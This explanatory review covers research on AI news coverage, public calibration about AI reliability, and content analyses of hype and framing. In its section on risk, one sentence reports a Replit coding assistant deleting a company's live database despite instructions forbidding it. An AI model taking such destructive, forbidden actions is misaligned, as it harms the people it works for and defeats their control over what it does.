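# How News Coverage Shapes What the Public Believes About AI Reliability and Risk

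## What it means to be right about AI, and how news could affect it

Most people with opinions about artificial intelligence (AI) have never tested an AI system methodically. Their opinions come from using chatbots, occasionally or every day, from hearing colleagues talk, and from following the news. Researchers in communication, psychology and computer science study what journalists write about AI, what the public believes about it, and how closely those beliefs match what the systems do. Much of this work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models are trained on enormous quantities of text to predict the next word. News coverage could lead people to trust these systems too much or too little, or to trust them about the right amount overall but for the wrong tasks.

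### Capability, reliability and risk

An AI system's capability is what it can do at its best, and its reliability is how consistently it gets a kind of task right in ordinary use. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both on the same questions and showed that they can differ widely. The Google team wrote 136 sets of four closely related easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and put each question to 18 current models six times. From those runs, they estimated how each model would do on a set if it tried each of the four questions four times. The chance that at least one of the sixteen tries would succeed was 98.5% or more for every model, while the chance that all sixteen would succeed ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

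Small error rates add up quickly when every try must succeed. A model that gets each try right 99% of the time, with its errors falling at random, gets sixteen in a row right only 85% of the time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Opus 5.5 trailed the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points when every try had to succeed. These figures overstate how often models get easy questions wrong in general, because the exam includes only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had answered incorrectly. People also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the basic versions right when working alone with pen and paper.

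More capable AI models are not necessarily more reliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out actions such as browsing the web or issuing refunds. Over those two years, accuracy rose a good deal but reliability rose only a little. Newer releases may be doing better. On the Google team's questions, the all-sixteen figure rose from 49.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% for Fable 5.2.

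Risk differs from reliability because it also depends on how much harm a failure does. Engineers traditionally calculate it by multiplying the probability of a failure by its severity. Rabanser and colleagues take the same approach. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability that an agent breaks a rule and the expected harm when it does. They keep this score out of their overall reliability average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a good average. A chatbot that often botches crossword clues is unreliable but nearly harmless, while a coding assistant that is usually right can still do serious damage. One made by the software firm Replit deleted a company's live database despite instructions forbidding it.

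### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between how confident people are in claims and how often those claims turn out to be true. If a well-calibrated person gives each of a hundred AI answers an 80% chance of being correct, about eighty should be correct. People are overconfident in AI when they believe it does a task better than it does, and underconfident when they believe it does the task worse. Discrimination, in the statistical sense, is the ability to tell the tasks AI does well from those it does badly, regardless of how much one trusts AI on average. To measure any of these, researchers need a measured fact or later outcome to check the belief against.

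The usual yardstick comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to state anything but their honest probabilities. In its common modern form, the Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

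Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Saying 50% every time earns 0.25 whatever happens.

In an invented example, an AI system attempts ten tasks and gets five right. Ann knows only that it succeeds about half the time, so she gives every task a 50% chance of success. Ben gives five tasks an 80% chance and the other five a 20% chance. The system succeeds on four of the tasks Ben rated at 80% and one of those he rated at 20%.

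| Number of tasks | AI succeeded? | Ann's estimate | Ann's squared gap | Ben's estimate | Ben's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | 50% | 0.25 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 1 | No | 50% | 0.25 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 1 | Yes | 50% | 0.25 | 20% | 0.64 |
| 4 | No | 50% | 0.25 | 20% | 0.04 |
| **Average over ten** | | **50%** | **0.25** | **50%** | **0.16** |

Ann and Ben both have an average trust of 50%, which matches the AI's actual success rate. Both are perfectly calibrated, because half of Ann's 50% tasks succeed, as do four in five of Ben's 80% tasks and one in five of his 20% tasks. Only Ben can discriminate between likely successes and likely failures. If each had to hand five of the ten tasks to the AI, Ben would get four good results, while Ann, choosing blindly, could expect two or three. A survey that reported only average trust would show no difference between them. If Ann had been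 overconfident and said 90% for every task, her score would have been 0.41.

Brier's own example followed the same pattern. Ten real rain forecasts scored 0.19 on the original scale, which runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). A forecaster who knew in advance that it would rain on three of the ten occasions, and said 30% every time, would have scored 0.42.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) put people in Ann's and Ben's position in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, and the people did poorly on both counts. Participants saw a model's answer with its explanation and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. They tended to overestimate the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal probabilities, participants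 became better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models tested, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, have long been superseded, so the size of the error is out of date, but the method is still the right one.

The models have trouble with discrimination too. *Hallucinations* are false statements that an AI system presents as fact, and a system that could spot its own would withhold them. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) collects measurements of how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its errors. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer got more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and typical results on factual questions fall between 0.70 and 0.85. (Ben, counting ties as half, gets 0.80.) Even with discrimination in that range, a model would have to withhold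 more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. Users therefore cannot rely on a chatbot's tone to tell its correct answers from its errors.

People get worse results than they could when they overrate or underrate AI. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) illustrates this with a mathematical model of office work. In one example, a worker succeeds at a task 75% of the time and an AI system succeeds 65% of the time. A worker who overrates the system and passes its output on unchecked drops to 65%, while one who underrates it and never uses it stays at 75%. A worker who delegated the task, caught every error and redid those cases by hand would succeed about 91% of the time, though checking takes effort and real checkers miss errors.

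### Why AI is hard to judge

People who are good at one task are usually good at similar ones. Someone who can prove a theorem, for example, can also count mugs. AI often breaks this pattern, and researchers call this "jagged intelligence", a term that suggests a jagged boundary between what AI can and cannot do (Bhatia, *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, 2026). In the Google test, 73% of the wrong answers involved seeing things in images. AI is also uneven at harder work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The same models were much stronger at coding, where a computer can check the result.

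Even a correct average can mislead. METR is best known for its "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. It doesn't measure how long an AI can work alone, though the phrase suggests that. The 50% is also an average across tasks, and a model's success rate on a particular task can be very different. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 model, on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows only the headline number is in Ann's position.

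The word "AI" also covers systems of very different quality. Someone who uses a small, fast model and someone who pays for the best one may hold opposite beliefs about how often chatbots err on simple questions, and both may be right about the system they know. News stories and survey questions about "AI" in general obscure this difference.

Accurate beliefs about AI can also become outdated. In 2018 Microsoft researchers announced that their machine translation had reached the level of professional human translators. Critics showed that the experiment was flawed, so doubting the claim was the better-calibrated position at the time. But Sharoff (2026) observes in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* that the claim looked much more reasonable by 2025. A reader who learned the rebuttal and stopped there would have gone from accurate to underconfident without changing any beliefs. The facts now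 change faster, and the tests used to establish them are becoming harder to rely on. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were describing capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

Personal experience often fails to correct such errors. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that workers' misjudgements of AI can persist through repeated use, and cites research on errors in both directions. In one study, unreliable AI advice left people three times less accurate and twice as confident. In another, from 2015, people were reluctant to use an algorithm after watching it perform, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. If use alone does not correct these misjudgements,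 news has more room to reduce them or make them worse.

### From event to policy in four links

News could shape policy through four steps: what happened, what journalists reported, what people came to believe, and what they want governments to do. The Google test shows how a result can be misunderstood between these steps. The team dated its paper 24 November 2026. Ten days later, the technology site GCN published Rojas (2026), *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, which opens by carefully separating "usually right" from "always right". A hurried reader might still conclude that the best chatbot gets 8% of easy questions wrong. It got about 2% wrong on single tries, and the questions were chosen to be troublesome. That misreading could easily affect the reader's opinion about whether hospitals or tax offices should be allowed to use such systems.

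Each link needs its own kind of evidence. Benchmarks and incident investigations help establish what happened, and predictions can be checked as time passes. Content analysis, the systematic coding of many texts by people or software, measures what journalists reported and, when repeated over several years, how coverage changes. A case study can compare a single story with the event it covers. Surveys record beliefs, and researchers can score them when the correct answers are known, as they have begun to do with the public's forecasts of AI progress. Surveys also record the demand for regulation, meaning how much, how strongly and in what form people want governments to control AI.

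None of this shows that one link caused the next. If heavy readers of technology news trust AI more, reading it may have increased their trust, or people who already like AI may read more about it. Researchers can separate the two explanations with a survey experiment, in which they give randomly chosen groups different texts and then ask everyone the same questions. However, reading one article for pay is a poor substitute for seeing years of headlines.

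People's survey answers can also differ from their behavior. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost no participants said they would use AI to think of another word for "enjoy", but 54% did when they faced the task.

Coverage can also affect policy without first changing public opinion, because officials read newspapers. Companies, in turn, supply much of the material journalists use. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), a study of AI coverage in leading American newspapers, describes news media and policymakers as influencing each other.

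### Framing, agenda-setting and hype

A story can be accurate in every sentence and still push readers one way. Its frame is the choice of which aspects of an issue to emphasize, such as benefits or drawbacks, and a framing effect is a change in opinion caused by that choice. In June 2026 the best AI model solved six or seven of ten research-level mathematics problems, and *Scientific American* headlined its story "AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet" (Howlett, 2026). "AI solves most of a set of research problems" would have been equally true. Framing effects are limited, though, because audiences rarely adopt a frame completely, and their education, values and experience of the topic affect how they interpret it (Vicsek and colleagues). A framing effect is also not necessarily an error, since a reader who had thought AI useless at mathematics would become better calibrated by reading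 the more flattering headline.

Agenda-setting is the effect that the amount of coverage has on which issues people and politicians think are important. A month of stories about chatbots giving bad medical advice could move AI up the list of public concerns without changing anyone's estimate of how often the advice is bad.

In everyday speech, "hype" means exaggeration. Sociologists of expectations, who study how promises about a technology attract money and political support, use the word more strictly. Following them, Vicsek and colleagues count coverage as hype only if it combines grand language (revolutions, breakthroughs, superlatives) with a rise in the amount of coverage. The rise is relative, so fifty articles a year can count if there were far fewer before. If the total volume is also large, they call it "massive-scale hype". Other scholars extend the term to visions of doom, so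 it is important to check what a given study counted. The counterpart of hype is disappointment rhetoric, meaning claims that a technology has fallen short of earlier promises. In a popular model, disappointment follows hype in a regular cycle, though critics regard this as folk theory.

Under the strict definition, hype can be true, because a technology may deserve superlatives and growing attention. So a finding that newspapers hyped AI in some year does not establish that their readers were overconfident. To establish that, someone would have to compare what readers believed with what the systems could do at the time.

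### Why worry is not a calibration error

Pollsters often ask whether people are more worried or more excited about AI. The answers don't show whether the public is right about AI, because a feeling can't be correct or incorrect. Two people may hold the same beliefs about AI, including that the chance of a serious accident is 2%, and still answer differently. One is worried because the accident would be terrible, and the other is excited about the 98% chance that it won't happen. A worried majority is therefore not proof that the public has been misinformed, or that it has seen through the industry's claims, though commentators treat it as such.

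People with opposite feelings about AI may share a high opinion of what it can do. Sharoff argues that enthusiasts and those who fear for humanity's survival both overstate AI's abilities. If so, both groups are making the same calibration error, even though a question about excitement would put them at opposite ends of the scale.

Worry about AI can rest on a factual mistake, such as a belief that chatbots get most simple questions wrong. To detect the mistake, a pollster has to ask about the fact itself, such as how many out of a hundred questions of a stated kind a named system would answer correctly. Opinions about regulation don't show whether someone's factual beliefs are accurate either. Someone with a perfect Brier score might want strict licensing of AI or none at all, depending on how much harm they will accept in return for the benefits.

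## Content analyses: the tone of AI news, who is quoted, and how AI is described

In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen, writing as director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, reviewed the research and concluded that coverage of AI is generally positive, tends to follow the industry's lead and often takes its claims at face value. Nielsen reports that many computer scientists privately complain that the press is relentlessly negative about AI and obsessed with "killer robots", and disagrees with them. Articles that support either view are easy to find, so content analysts try to avoid cherry-picking by choosing articles according to a rule and recording the same things about each one.

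### How a content analysis works

Researchers usually start by searching a news archive, and much of what they find is irrelevant. Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026), in *Covering AI in Danish business*, studied how Danish media covered AI in Danish companies during 2025. Their search produced 1,203 articles, of which they kept 498. Most of the others mentioned AI only in passing or had nothing to do with a Danish company, and 83 were duplicates. Searches can also miss relevant articles. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, searched for "artificial intelligence" and its German equivalents but not for "AI", because the abbreviation also matched text such as authors' initials. They therefore missed any article that used only the abbreviation.

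The next step is to write a codebook, the rules for classifying each article. Vestergaard and colleagues, three journalists, first tried a five-point scale from strongly positive to strongly negative. When they each coded the same ten articles, all three agreed on the tone only 25% of the time. They had trouble telling "weakly" from "strongly", so they cut the scale to positive, neutral and negative. Agreement improved, but the new scale no longer distinguished mildly hopeful headlines from triumphant ones.

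Even a three-point scale for tone can be misleading. One headline given as an example of negative tone is "Missed robot gains are costly in the construction industry". On its face, that is a complaint that builders have too few robots. A reader who believed it would think more highly of the technology, so negative tone is a poor guide to whether an article makes AI look unreliable.

Coders will sometimes agree by luck, so researchers usually correct for chance. Zai and colleagues used a measure called Brennan and Prediger's kappa. It assumes that coders who guess are equally likely to choose each of the *k* categories:

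kappa = (observed agreement − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A kappa of 1 means coders agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. With three categories, two coders guessing at random would agree a third of the time. If they agree on 80% of articles, kappa is (0.80 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.70. The eleven coders in Zai and colleagues' study scored 0.70 for identifying which frame a statement used and 0.72 for identifying who was speaking. A high score shows that coders applied the rules in the same way, but the rules themselves could still be poor.

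### What software gets wrong

Coding articles by hand is slow, so many researchers use software. Zai and colleagues used both methods and compared the results. Their sample covered November 2020 to November 2022 and came from eight newspapers, one quality paper and one tabloid each from the US, the UK, Germany and Switzerland. It contained 1,588 articles that offered some interpretation of AI. The human coders recorded each frame, who voiced it and, where the frame allowed, whether the speaker was for or against AI.

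The researchers then tried to reproduce this by computer. One program picked out named people and organizations that were the grammatical subjects of sentences. Another sorted the articles' vocabulary into 100 topics and estimated whether the language was positive or negative. Two of the researchers assigned each topic to a frame from its 15 most representative words.

| | Human coders | Software |
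|---|---|---|
| **Share of voices** | | |
| Journalists | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| Business | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| Scientists | 11.5% | 20.8% |
| Politicians | 3.2% | 32.8% |
| **Share of frames** | | |
| Progress | 35.5% | 29.6% |
| Scientific and technical uncertainty | 16.0% | 8.3% |
| Economic consequences | 13.1% | 16.7% |

The software was fairly good at identifying what the articles were about but bad at identifying who was speaking. It missed most of the journalists' commentary because journalists rarely name themselves in their own articles. Articles identify politicians by name and title, and the software counted them as speakers even when an article only mentioned them.

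The software also struggled with tone. It found mostly unfavorable statements about progress and the economy, while the human coders found mostly favorable ones. Zai and colleagues blame the software's inability to take context into account. A report on AI that finds tumors early, for example, may be full of grim words and still be good news. A team that relied on the software alone would have described a rather negative debate led by politicians, whereas the human coders described a mostly positive one in which journalists made most of the statements.

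Software applies the same rule to every article and can process far more articles than a team of students could. Zai and colleagues suggest that large language models might handle context better, though it would be harder to see how the models produced their results. Until someone checks a program's output against human coding, its findings about topics deserve more trust than those about tone or speakers.

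### Three American newspapers before ChatGPT

Vicsek and colleagues used human coders and a much smaller sample. Three graduate students coded 208 articles for 40 variables, and their agreement was generally above 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure. The articles were published between July 2021 and June 2022, and all of them mentioned AI in the title or first paragraph. Of these, 100 came from the *Wall Street Journal*, 60 from the *New York Times* and 48 from the *Washington Post*.

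Benefits were more prominent in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. Fewer articles were entirely one-sided, with 18% mentioning only benefits and 15% only costs. In the *Journal*, 58% of articles were mainly about benefits and 27% mainly about costs. Articles mainly about costs outnumbered those mainly about benefits in the *Times* (43% to 38%) and the *Post* (50% to 29%).

The overall lead for benefits therefore comes largely from the *Journal*, which published almost half the articles. If each newspaper counted equally, the figures would be about 42% for benefits and 40% for costs. Elite American coverage that year looks positive when averaged across articles, but nearly balanced when averaged across newspapers.

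The coders also recorded which benefits and drawbacks each article mentioned. The most common benefit was that AI is fast, capable or works well (57% of articles), and the most common drawback was that it has shortcomings (53%). Some articles included both, for instance by reporting that a system did well on some tasks and couldn't handle others. Readers need that kind of information to tell what AI does well from what it does badly. An average tone score can't capture it, because an article that praised AI for the tasks it does badly and criticized it for the tasks it does well would also score as balanced.

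Most of the articles contained neither hype nor disappointment rhetoric. Disappointment was more common than hype and could be the whole point of an article, whereas hype tended to appear in a sentence or two linked to someone in the industry. The *Times* looked back at IBM's Watson, which had once won a television quiz, and called it "a sobering example of the pitfalls of technological hype and hubris". Even the *Journal*, a business newspaper, ran articles attacking AI hype, including one headlined "Why Artificial Intelligence Isn't Intelligent".

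The articles were more positive about AI's future than about its present. Among those that dealt only with the present, 48% were mainly about drawbacks and 39% mainly about benefits. About 41% of all articles compared the present with the future, and the great majority of these presented AI as likely to improve in at least some respects.

### Do sources set the tone?

Vicsek and colleagues also checked whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion. They counted university researchers as having a stake if they were working on the product, because academics also have careers and funding to think about. Four-fifths of the articles quoted at least one person with a stake.

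| Sources quoted | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only invested sources | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested and other sources | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| No invested sources (including articles that quoted nobody) | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Articles that quoted only invested sources were almost four times as likely to predict a brighter future as articles that quoted only other sources.

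One explanation is that people with a stake in a product promote it, and reporters who call nobody else pass on their enthusiasm. Another is that the choice of story determines both the sources and the tone. A reporter covering a product launch will call the company that made the product, and the article would probably be upbeat whoever else it quoted. A reporter covering a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match will call lawyers and campaigners. If the second explanation is right, adding a skeptic to the launch story might change its tone very little.

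Differences between newspapers can explain only part of the gap of 59 percentage points. If sources had no effect within any newspaper, every article quoting only invested sources came from the *Journal*, and every article quoting none came from the *Post*, the shares of mainly positive articles would be 58% and 29%, a gap of 29 points.

Differences in topic could explain more. Vestergaard and colleagues found that tone depended heavily on topic, though they did not code sources. Among the Danish articles, 72% of those about efficiency and company finances were positive, while 78% of those about companies that made little or no use of AI were negative.

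Sources don't completely control an article's tone. Of the *Times* articles that quoted only invested sources, 38% still emphasized costs, compared with 7% in the *Journal*. Vicsek and colleagues read the critical articles closely and found that the reporters had supplied the criticism themselves. This fits with Zai and colleagues' finding that journalists do most of the interpreting. A better test would compare how outlets that quoted different sources covered the same product launch. Even that wouldn't be decisive, because a skeptical reporter is more likely to look for skeptical people to quote.

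Vicsek and colleagues judged whole articles, while Zai and colleagues judged individual statements, so their seemingly conflicting results about politicians can both be right. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, 63% of the 35 articles that quoted politicians or government sources were mainly about AI's drawbacks. Zai and colleagues found that politicians spoke favorably about AI in two-thirds of their statements about progress and 82% of those about the economy. For example, an article about the dangers of face recognition might quote a senator who wants to restrict it and also thinks AI is good for business.

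### How much of the talking the industry does

Estimates of the industry's share of AI coverage range from about an eighth to two-thirds, depending mostly on what researchers count. In a 2018 study of British news, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen found that 33% of distinct sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from academia. Nielsen adds that nearly 60% of the articles were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. In Zai and colleagues' sample, business people made 13% of statements about AI. Excluding journalists' own statements, business people made 36% and scientists made 31%.

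Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* found the highest figure, with 67% of the people quoted in the *New York Times* articles it examined from January to March 2024 working in commercial technology. The studies covered different countries and newspapers and counted different things, so their figures don't show that the industry's share doubled between 2018 and 2024.

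Critics of AI get much less space. Vicsek and colleagues found activists in only eight of their 208 articles, and seven of those eight were mainly about costs. Zai and colleagues counted interest groups, ordinary citizens and nonscientific experts as civil society, which made about 9% of the statements. When its members discussed whether AI would be a boon or a disaster for humanity, 44% of their statements were negative, compared with 13% of those by business people.

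There is some evidence that AI changed who gets quoted. *AI hype in journalism* (Dodds and colleagues, 2026), the introduction to a special issue of *Digital Journalism*, reports that government officials were the usual sources in earlier coverage of automation, and that technology executives replaced them once AI became the dominant theme. The claim appears to rest on *Automating Essential Work* (2026), a study of news about recycling, so it may not hold for journalism as a whole.

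In recycling news, technology executives appeared as sources only after AI arrived in the industry. Companies selling AI to recycling plants arrived at the same time, so reporters had new people to interview. Workers were almost entirely absent, and none of the articles quoted a recycling sorter. Articles about earlier automation had stressed efficiency, while those about AI stressed accuracy and included less about how the technology could fail. If coverage of other industries changed in the same way, readers would have seen more promises of reliability and less about errors, but evidence from one industry can't establish that.

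News organizations can have a stake in AI themselves. Dodds and colleagues describe people at the Associated Press relabeling existing automation projects as "AI", which helped them win funding and legitimacy. The researchers call journalists both makers and watchers of hype.

### Why studies disagree about hype

Most published research supports Nielsen's view. Brause and co-authors reviewed 30 studies in 2023 and found, in words Nielsen quotes, "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Valderrama Barragán, Tironi and colleagues (2025), in *From Industry Hype to Emerging Criticism*, found much the same in Chile. They used software to analyze nearly 7,000 articles, in which American technology companies were prominent and critical issues were rare but becoming more common. They also note that most earlier research dealt with Western countries and the English-language press, so the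 30 studies are less varied than a reader might expect from their number.

*AI Hype Through an African Lens* (Nkoala, Matsilele and colleagues, 2025) studied 724 online articles from 26 African countries and concluded that the coverage fueled hype. By contrast, Magalhães and Smit, who studied the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo*, reject the idea that journalists have systematically hyped AI, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. They found a recurring message they call "open-ended technological inevitability", meaning that AI will have a great impact whatever anyone does, though nobody knows what kind.

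| Study | Articles from | What the researchers judged | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valderrama Barragán and colleagues | Four Chilean newspapers, 2008–2023 | Topics, actors and critical terms, by software | Industry prominent, little criticism |
| Magalhães and Smit | Three newspapers in the US, the Netherlands and Brazil, June 2020–September 2023 | Recurring themes | AI as inevitable, with an uncertain course |
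| Zai and colleagues | Eight newspapers in four countries, November 2020–November 2022 | Individual statements | Mostly favorable |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Three US dailies, July 2021–June 2022 | Whole articles | Slightly more benefits than costs, more disappointment than hype |
| Nkoala and colleagues | Online news in 26 African countries, June 2022–December 2023 | Sections, authors, word counts and language | Hype, both hopeful and fearful |
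| Vestergaard and colleagues | Danish media, 2025, AI in companies only | Headlines and subheadings | 47% positive, 32% neutral, 21% negative |

Timing accounts for some of the disagreement. Vicsek and colleagues studied a lull in AI coverage, after a peak in 2019 and before the surge that followed ChatGPT. They count coverage as hype only when attention is growing, so an article full of superlatives could count as hype in 2023 but not in early 2022.

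The choice of outlet matters at least as much. In Denmark, 54% of articles in the trade press were positive and 11% negative, while national news media were almost evenly split, with 38% positive and 34% negative. Local media published no negative articles. The national figures are similar to those for the *New York Times* three or four years earlier. The positive Danish average is largely due to trade publications, whose readers may want to know what to buy. The selection of subjects also made the average more positive, because the sample left out articles about AI in schools, politics or health unless they also involved a Danish company.

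Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "hype" means. Vicsek and colleagues use the term only for enthusiastic language. Nkoala and colleagues also count fearful articles, such as one that warned of a "bloodbath" for jobs, and argue that even neutral explainers add to hype by driving interest in AI. Their sample includes an article from the news agency AFP headlined "Musk's AI letter is a 'hot mess' of hype, say critics". Such a broad definition seems to cover almost any article about AI. Magalhães and Smit deny that journalists systematically hyped AI, but they think that presenting it as inevitable has served the interests of the big technology companies, and Nkoala and colleagues might well count that kind of coverage as hype.

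The African study is more informative about where the articles came from. AFP supplied 15% of them, more than any other source. The technology site Research Snipers supplied 13%, and press releases made up 9%. The Danish team excluded press releases sent out by the country's main news agency, which probably made its sample less promotional.

Nkoala and colleagues found that African journalists, news organizations and content creators produced 29% of the articles and Western news organizations and journalists produced 26%, which contradicts the statement in their abstract that Western authors dominate the coverage. Three team members coded some of the articles separately and settled their differences by discussion, but the study reports no agreement score for its reading of the language, so it's hard to tell how far another team would have reached the same conclusions.

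CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, searched American coverage for four dramatic ways of framing AI and found that more than 95% of articles used none of them. Many of these articles were straightforward financial reports. Studies that require AI to be the central topic, or that drop articles without a clear interpretation, leave out many such articles and so make AI news look more opinionated than it is.

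### Language that gives AI a mind

Journalists often write about AI systems as if they were people. For example, "ChatGPT wrote the letter" presents the system as something that acts, and "ChatGPT understood the question" also implies that it has a mind. Critics worry that such language exaggerates what the systems can do.

*Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* measured how often news coverage describes language models as acting or thinking. Nguyen and co-authors collected 18,032 articles about AI published between 2022 and 2024 by 15 English-language outlets across Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East. Software picked out the 1,631 articles that were mainly about language models, and then the 2,188 sentences in which a model was the grammatical subject. People coded those sentences, with agreement scores of 0.76 for language about acting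 and 0.78 for language about thinking.

Among the articles about language models, 45.5% presented the technology as an agent, but only 8.8% (about 140 articles, or 0.8% of the whole collection) credited it with something like thought. None described a model as having feelings or experiences. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because the method would miss sentences in which the model isn't the subject, such as "I asked ChatGPT for its opinion".

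Language that attributes thinking to AI varied between outlets but not between regions. It was more common than expected in the *New York Times*, the *Straits Times* and AFP, which suggests that it depends more on a newsroom's habits than on national culture. Some writers used it when repeating company claims and others used it as shorthand, but critics used it too, for instance by calling chatbots "bullshitters", a word that implies a mind but also warns readers that the answers may be false. Counting such language therefore doesn't measure exaggeration. Only about 6% of the sentences contained a negation that denied the model agency, so readers who took the language literally would seldom have seen it corrected.

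The pictures in AI coverage also seem undramatic. In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues examined 818 images from articles about AI in six German print publications from 2019, 2022 and 2023. Human figures appeared more often than robots.

### What the counts leave out

The coders in these studies did not check whether the articles were accurate. Vicsek and colleagues, for example, recorded whether an article described AI as working well without checking whether it did. In 2021 a *Times* writer wrote that AI systems "can be clunky and erratic at times", and the coders would have coded that sentence the same way if it had been false.

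The tone of coverage doesn't show whether it is accurate, because there is no correct share of positive articles. If a translation system gets 95% of sentences right, a newspaper that gives equal space to its successes and failures could lead readers to trust it too little. If a legal chatbot invents half of its citations, the same balance could leave readers with about the right level of trust on average, and a mildly favorable article could lead them to trust it too much. To judge the coverage, someone would have to compare each article's claims with tests of the system from that time.

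Vestergaard and colleagues came closest to checking coverage against independent data, though on how many companies use AI rather than how well it works. They cite European Union statistics showing that 42% of Danish companies used AI in 2025, yet only 27 of the 498 articles they analyzed were mainly about companies with little or no AI. Someone who relied on these articles might overestimate how widespread AI was, even if every article was true. They also cite a survey by a Danish business organization in which 73% of the members using AI said it had made them more efficient, while 27% said it had directly improved revenue or earnings.

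Content analysis also can't show what readers took from the articles. Most of these studies count a short item on an inside page as much as a widely read front-page story. People who see only the headline may get a different message from those who read the whole article. Nkoala and colleagues write that hyped coverage can steer policy and shape public expectations, but they studied texts, not readers or officials.

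Vicsek and colleagues are more careful about this. Their sample ends in June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT. They suggest that articles about AI's current flaws may have implied that the future would be much like the present. If so, regular readers would have been badly prepared for what came next. But two-fifths of the articles compared the present with the future, and most of those predicted that AI would improve. The coding doesn't measure which of these messages readers remembered.

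## How coverage has changed over time: hype, disappointment and alarm

Newspapers were writing about AI's failures long before 2021. In 1988 the *New York Times* reported a "retrenchment" in the AI industry, which had promised but not delivered machines that could recognize objects or reason like a human. Researchers who follow coverage over decades can see how often this disappointment has recurred and whether it predicted how AI developed next.

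### Thirty years of one newspaper

The longest record of this coverage comes from Fast and Horvitz's *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They searched more than 3 million articles that the *New York Times* published between January 1986 and mid-2016 and found about 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three online workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was about AI's future, and marked any hopes or concerns it expressed.

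AI's share of the newspaper's articles fell after 1987, at the start of an "AI winter", a collapse in enthusiasm for the field. The share reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009, as neural networks were getting much better at language and perception. Despite these swings, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one throughout the 30 years.

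Particular worries did change. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988, and many of the later articles that raised the subject discussed earlier disappointments. The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. That increase is based on only 231 mentions of the fear in 30 years, found by workers who labelled the paragraphs. The labelling rule was also lenient, since a paragraph counted if just one worker ticked it. When the researchers checked the rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. Requiring two ticks would have removed those errors but missed 41% of the real examples.

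Vicsek and colleagues counted articles about AI in the *Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from 2010 to 2024. They found very few until 2015, then a steady rise to a peak in 2019, a decline, and a surge in 2023. Fast and Horvitz saw coverage take off in 2009, but they included any article with a relevant paragraph, whereas Vicsek and colleagues included only articles that a news database listed as mainly about AI. It seems that in the early 2010s journalists mentioned AI more and more but seldom made it their subject.

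Whether coverage is "rising" also depends on the starting point. The year before ChatGPT's release had less coverage than 2019 but still much more than the early 2010s. Someone using the strict definition of hype, which requires growing attention, could classify that year as hype or not.

### The hype cycle and its critics

Many people explain such ups and downs with the hype cycle, a model that the consulting firm Gartner introduced in 1995. *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism* (2025) describes five stages. First, an innovation attracts attention. Publicity then raises expectations to a peak that the technology can't meet. Products disappoint, and interest sinks into a "trough of disillusionment". People who persist gradually learn what the technology is good for, and it finally becomes an ordinary, useful tool, a stage called the "plateau of productivity".

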